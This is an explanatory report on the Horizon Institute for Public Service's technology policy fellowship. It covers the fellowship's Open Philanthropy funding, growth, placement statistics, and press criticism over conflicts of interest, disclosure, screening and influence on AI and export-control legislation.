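Horizon's fundraising policy requires it to work independently of its donors. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon will not accept money from prospective donors who appear to want to use the fellowship to influence "specific policy outcomes", but he gave no example of a gift it had refused. He also said that Horizon takes no policy positions, does not teach any to its fellows, and leaves the fellows' work to them and their hosts.

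The policy depends on Horizon's judgment of a donor's motives and rules out a fairly narrow set of them. Horizon would presumably turn away a drug company that wanted fellows to weaken a particular bill. Open Philanthropy wanted more people in Washington who cared about the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. Horizon's policy probably would not have ruled this out, because it is a hope about who works in government and what they pay attention to, even though it could well change government policy.

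### Growth to 2026

Horizon had two employees and one volunteer in 2022. It spent $4.2 million in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024, and ended 2024 with net assets of $19.9 million, enough for nearly four years of spending at the 2024 rate. By the summer of 2025, it advertised a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni. If that number includes the first 15 fellows, the three classes from 2023 to 2025 averaged at least 23 fellows each. Horizon gave no target size in its call for the 2026 class, which was due to start work in the summer of 2026.

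Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellowships were too small to meet the need and that the government should have this expertise on its permanent staff. Horizon therefore began offering cheaper kinds of help to many more people. In its first year or so, it ran a weekend in Washington with Brown University's Pandemic Center for people interested in biosecurity careers, and a webinar series with a center at Texas A&M University and the nonprofit SeedAI. Together with campus talks and individual coaching, these programs reached a few hundred people. In November 2023, Horizon also launched a careers website, emergingtechpolicy.org.

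Horizon next added the Career Accelerator, which helps people start careers in AI policy. It had launched a pilot by 2025, according to a Horizon job advertisement. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, lists the accelerator among Horizon's programs on its job board page *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. People who use the accelerator or the website are much harder to count than fellows because Horizon doesn't pay them or place them with a host. Any total that combines them with fellows would be a weaker measure of what Horizon has achieved.

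### Placement and retention

Horizon reports that 100 percent of its fellows have found placements and that most receive more than one offer. The significance of the placement rate depends on when someone starts to count as a fellow. Under Open Philanthropy's rules, finalists became fellows only after they found a host, so the placement rate for fellows was 100 percent by definition. For the first round, Open Philanthropy instead counted finalists, all 15 of whom found a host.

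Horizon now calls participants "fellows" from the start of training, which makes its figure more informative. The figure may still exclude people who withdrew before matching.

In the same advertisement, Horizon says that more than 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles, and that 100 percent moved into policy, public service or a graduate program. Both figures can be true if the remaining alumni went to graduate school. Founders Pledge had earlier reported that everyone who completed the fellowship stayed in policy and public service.

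Both figures seem to describe what alumni did first after the fellowship. Lisa Einstein would count as a success because she stayed at CISA, even though she resigned in February 2025. Policy roles can also include jobs at think tanks and perhaps at advocacy groups, so 90 percent is not the share who joined the government. Horizon mentions only "dozens" of alumni, so a few people changing jobs could noticeably change the percentage.

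The numbers come from Horizon, which uses them to attract applicants and donors. Founders Pledge did its own checking by interviewing several current and former fellows and other people in the policy world. The fellows all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay. These interviews are useful evidence, but Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, and fellows who owe their jobs to a program are likely to speak well of it. Founders Pledge also cautioned that it was too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers with confidence.

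A high retention rate would be likely even if the fellowship had very little effect on fellows' careers. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon has to select people who are willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run. Many of them might have found policy jobs anyway, especially those who already had experience, including at least half a dozen of the first 15 fellows.

In some cases the help looks more decisive. Zwetsloot described a fellow who helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' free COVID test and mask program, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. But a few such cases can't show what difference the fellowship usually makes.

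A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection and check where both groups were working several years later. If 90 percent of the fellows and 80 percent of those applicants were working in policy, the fellowship would have changed the careers of perhaps one fellow in ten. If only 30 percent of the applicants were, its effect would be much larger. Horizon's published figures are consistent with either result.

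## Press scrutiny of privately funded fellows, and the replies

Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* on October 13, 2023, when Horizon was about a year old. Much of the later criticism of the fellowship draws on his reporting.

### What Politico documented

Bordelon found Horizon fellows in four Senate offices that mattered to AI legislation. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main allies on the subject, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI development, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Current and former fellows were also working for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

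This part of the article is well sourced. Much of it came from Horizon's own website, and several of the offices discussed their fellows with Bordelon.

There is less evidence about what the fellows did there. Bordelon wrote that they "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". He cited an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among a congressional fellow's activities. He also cited photographs of a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, which showed at least two fellows, from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices.

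The web page was a job description, and Open Philanthropy had used the same words in 2021, before it had chosen any fellows. The photographs show that fellows could get into an important meeting, but not that they affected its outcome. Bordelon did not identify any bill or provision that a fellow had written.

The offices mostly played down their fellows' roles. Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". Heinrich's office said senior staff always supervised its fellow. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that includes AI research provisions. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond.

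The most specific lobbying in the article was by Jeff Alstott, a RAND Corporation researcher who was not a fellow. In April 2023, he emailed a detailed AI licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's spokesperson said that the money did not affect its recommendations and that Alstott wanted the proposal kept private because it was unfinished.

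### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of POGO told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He also thought they should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. He saw a conflict of interest in the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress".

Bordelon listed many links between Open Philanthropy and two of the leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2016, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Dustin Moskovitz's software company, Asana. OpenAI and Asana also shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.

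The personal ties to Anthropic were closer. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He had also once shared a home with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, called it "misguided" to think the organization, its funders or its grantees were motivated by money. He said the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

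These replies address personal enrichment better than conflict of interest. If Anthropic prospered, Moskovitz would have more to give away, including to the causes the fellowship served. Muehlhauser, as a director, had a duty to Anthropic whether or not he owned any of it. He is also the most direct link to the fellowship, because he was the program officer responsible for it in 2021. Horizon had taken over by the time Bordelon wrote, so the link is weaker for the fellows then in Congress.

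It is also unclear which policy would have benefited the companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few firms could cope with it. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden those firms and leave smaller developers alone. Both could be right, since the leading firms would pay most of the costs, but a newcomer trying to catch up might not be able to afford a license.

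OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to require licenses, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". A fellow who helped write a licensing bill would have been helping one company connected to Open Philanthropy while going against the stated view of the other.

Stretton's standard is stricter than the Senate's rule, which covers the interests of a company or industry that pays a fellow. Applied literally, Stretton's standard would stop almost any philanthropy with views on AI from paying for an AI specialist in Congress, unless the specialist worked on something else. That may be sensible, but it would exclude much more than Horizon.

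Fellows who had worked for AI companies raise a separate problem. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Remco Zwetsloot about this "revolving door", he said that such people do not necessarily support their old employers and that some are quite critical of them. This is a fair point about individuals, but it doesn't address the possibility that a fellow hopes to return to the industry. Horizon does, however, look for people who want to stay in public service.

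### When AI companies pay

AI companies were paying for other fellows much more directly. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that AAAS had sent six AI specialists to the Senate that October. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied roughly 35 percent of the money. The fellows went to the Senate Banking Committee and five senators' offices, including Heinrich's and Rounds's, which already had Horizon fellows.

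The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and also advised OpenAI. He proposed it to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July and then asked friends, many of whom ran the companies, to contribute. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative. AAAS said the companies could not influence who became a fellow or where they went.

Stretton objected to this arrangement too, and compared it to big banks funding staff on the Banking Committee. The comparison fits the AAAS group better than Horizon, since the companies funding the group had an obvious commercial stake in the laws the fellows might work on. Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. But it gave AAAS $150,000 to help start the company-backed program. Zwetsloot described the money as "leftover general funds" and cited the urgent need for AI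 talent in Congress.

TechCongress had gone further to avoid such conflicts. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was its first backer, but by late 2023 it had operated for two years as an independent nonprofit that refused corporate money. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that he considered it a "red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. Horizon recruits specialists in a few technologies, so it can't use that safeguard in the same way.

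Moore said that two-thirds of TechCongress's fellows wanted to stay in Congress but that just under a third could. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, saw this turnover as a separate problem, because offices lose the expertise as soon as they gain it. Zwetsloot also wanted permanent government experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower the offices.

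### Disclosure

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said that Open Philanthropy's use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the program's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He compared the arrangement to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a supposedly separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress.

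Lazzaro (2023) went further in a Fortune newsletter titled *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

Open Philanthropy ran the first round under its own name and published a list of all 15 fellows, and its grant page gave the total cost and named the fellows' host organizations. "Covertly" is therefore wrong for that round. Zwetsloot's team also had an ordinary reason to create Horizon, because it needed its own legal entity to pay fellows directly.

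The charge has more force for the period after Horizon took over. In October 2023, Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy. Levine would not disclose how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the initial grant. He said the number was "in flux" and depended on how many fellows extended their placements. By then, Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million, nearly all of Horizon's launch money. Levine may have been right that nobody could yet say how much of it would go to fellows, but either man could have disclosed the grant.

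Six weeks later, Zwetsloot did tell the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy had provided "launch grants", though the interview gives no amount. Since then, large gifts through donor-advised funds have made it harder for outsiders to find out who funds Horizon. Horizon did not provide the "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from" that Skaggs asked for, though he had little evidence that it meant to hide anything.

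### Agenda

Raji was more worried that people who feared an AI catastrophe would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. She called the network's focus "almost like a caricature" of what people were experiencing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called that focus "speculative science fiction".

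Venkatasubramanian also said that one concern might displace another because Congress spends so little time on technology that "we get one shot" before it moves on. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. Analysts can do both, but his point was about Congress, where a committee that devotes its one AI bill to catastrophic risk may not take up bias for years.

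Horizon replied that it gives fellows no agenda. Zwetsloot told Bordelon that the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He gave the Chronicle examples of fellows' work that had little to do with an AI takeover: auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and biotechnology research in Russia. The House Science Committee said that its fellow worked on the committee's priorities, which included American competitiveness and fairness.

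These examples count against the idea that Horizon gives fellows instructions, but Horizon can still have influence through its choice of fellows. Zwetsloot argues for the fellowship on the grounds that many offices have no one who understands the technology. In such an office, the fellow may decide which problems to bring to the senator's attention. Zwetsloot also said in 2023 that the work was "up to the fellow and the host organization".

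In late 2023, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described effective altruists as dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. The following year, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta had caused key lawmakers to soften their warnings. Representative Ted Lieu had once said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI. By 2024, he co-chaired the House AI Task Force and was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on the technology.

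Even if the fellows were steering Congress toward catastrophic risk, they could not withstand ordinary industry lobbying. This suggests that in 2023 the critics overestimated how firmly one network controlled the debate, though it does not show that bias and privacy received the attention Raji wanted.

### Screening

Spokespeople for Open Philanthropy and Horizon said that neither organization screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Levine told Bordelon that the people who later founded Horizon had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows" even then. Whether these statements are accurate depends on the period.

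The replies are hard to accept in full for the first round, in 2021. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* listed alignment with Open Philanthropy's longtermist priorities as a selection criterion, and applicants had to write about how their plans fitted its goals. Even if Levine is right that Open Philanthropy's own staff did not read applications, Zwetsloot's team was selecting on its behalf, using criteria that favored people who shared its concerns. Open Philanthropy also reserved a say in renewals, which fits poorly with the claim that it had no active role in placement, although it may never have used that power.

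Open Philanthropy's language was softer by the second round, in 2022. Bordelon quoted a document that it last updated that August, shortly before Horizon took over the selection. The document said the program was open to people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in how technology would affect the long term, but that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation".

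People can be interested in catastrophic risk without holding a particular belief about it. A biologist could want to prevent pandemics and still think that fears of an AI takeover are silly. Such a person would presumably have been welcome under the 2022 wording. Still, applicants could see from the document which interests Open Philanthropy cared about, and people who worried about long-term AI risk were more likely to have those interests.

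There is much less evidence against the denial for Horizon itself. By October 2023, its fellowship page no longer contained the 2022 language, and its later criteria do not include sharing a funder's priorities. Horizon's statement is plausible, though hard to check, for the classes it recruited after 2022. It can't be applied to the class Open Philanthropy advertised for in 2021.

### Export controls and Senator Banks

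In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered fellows' work on restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. The Examiner found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mentioned such work. One had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

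Neither case shows a fellow pushing an office toward a policy it did not want. Export controls are the bureau's job, and many national security hawks with no connection to effective altruism support them too.

The article's most suggestive example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defense bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker NVIDIA's dealings with China.

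The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. Its only evidence that the fellow had was an overlap in timing and subject. The fellow may well have worked on the bill, since congressional staff do such work, but showing that the fellow changed it would require drafts, emails or a colleague's account.

Horizon told the Examiner that it did not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that host organizations entirely determined the fellows' work. This was a stronger claim than Zwetsloot's in 2023, when he had said that fellows helped decide what they worked on. A source close to Horizon said that fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. Some had published essays criticizing predictions of an AI apocalypse or opposing heavy regulation.

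The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon fellows had also gone to the White House and to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. These placements make it hard to describe the fellowship as a Democratic project, despite Moskovitz's donations to Democrats. They are weaker evidence about whether Horizon promotes a particular view of AI, because people in both parties worry about catastrophic risk and about China.

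The article also described Open Philanthropy's first $2.9 million as seed funding for Horizon, but that grant funded the 2022 class, which predates Horizon.

### After the articles

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called its ideology "dangerous", according to Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). Neither man's quoted remarks mention Horizon, and Fox News's *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (2026), by Mizell, criticized Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving.

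There is no public sign that Congress or a federal agency has opened an inquiry into Horizon, or that either chamber has changed its rules on fellows because of the coverage. Offices have continued to take fellows. TechCongress (2026) pictured Horizon fellows with its own fellows at a launch event on Capitol Hill in January 2026, and the Horizon Fellowship accepted applications for full-time 2027 placements until August 30, 2026.
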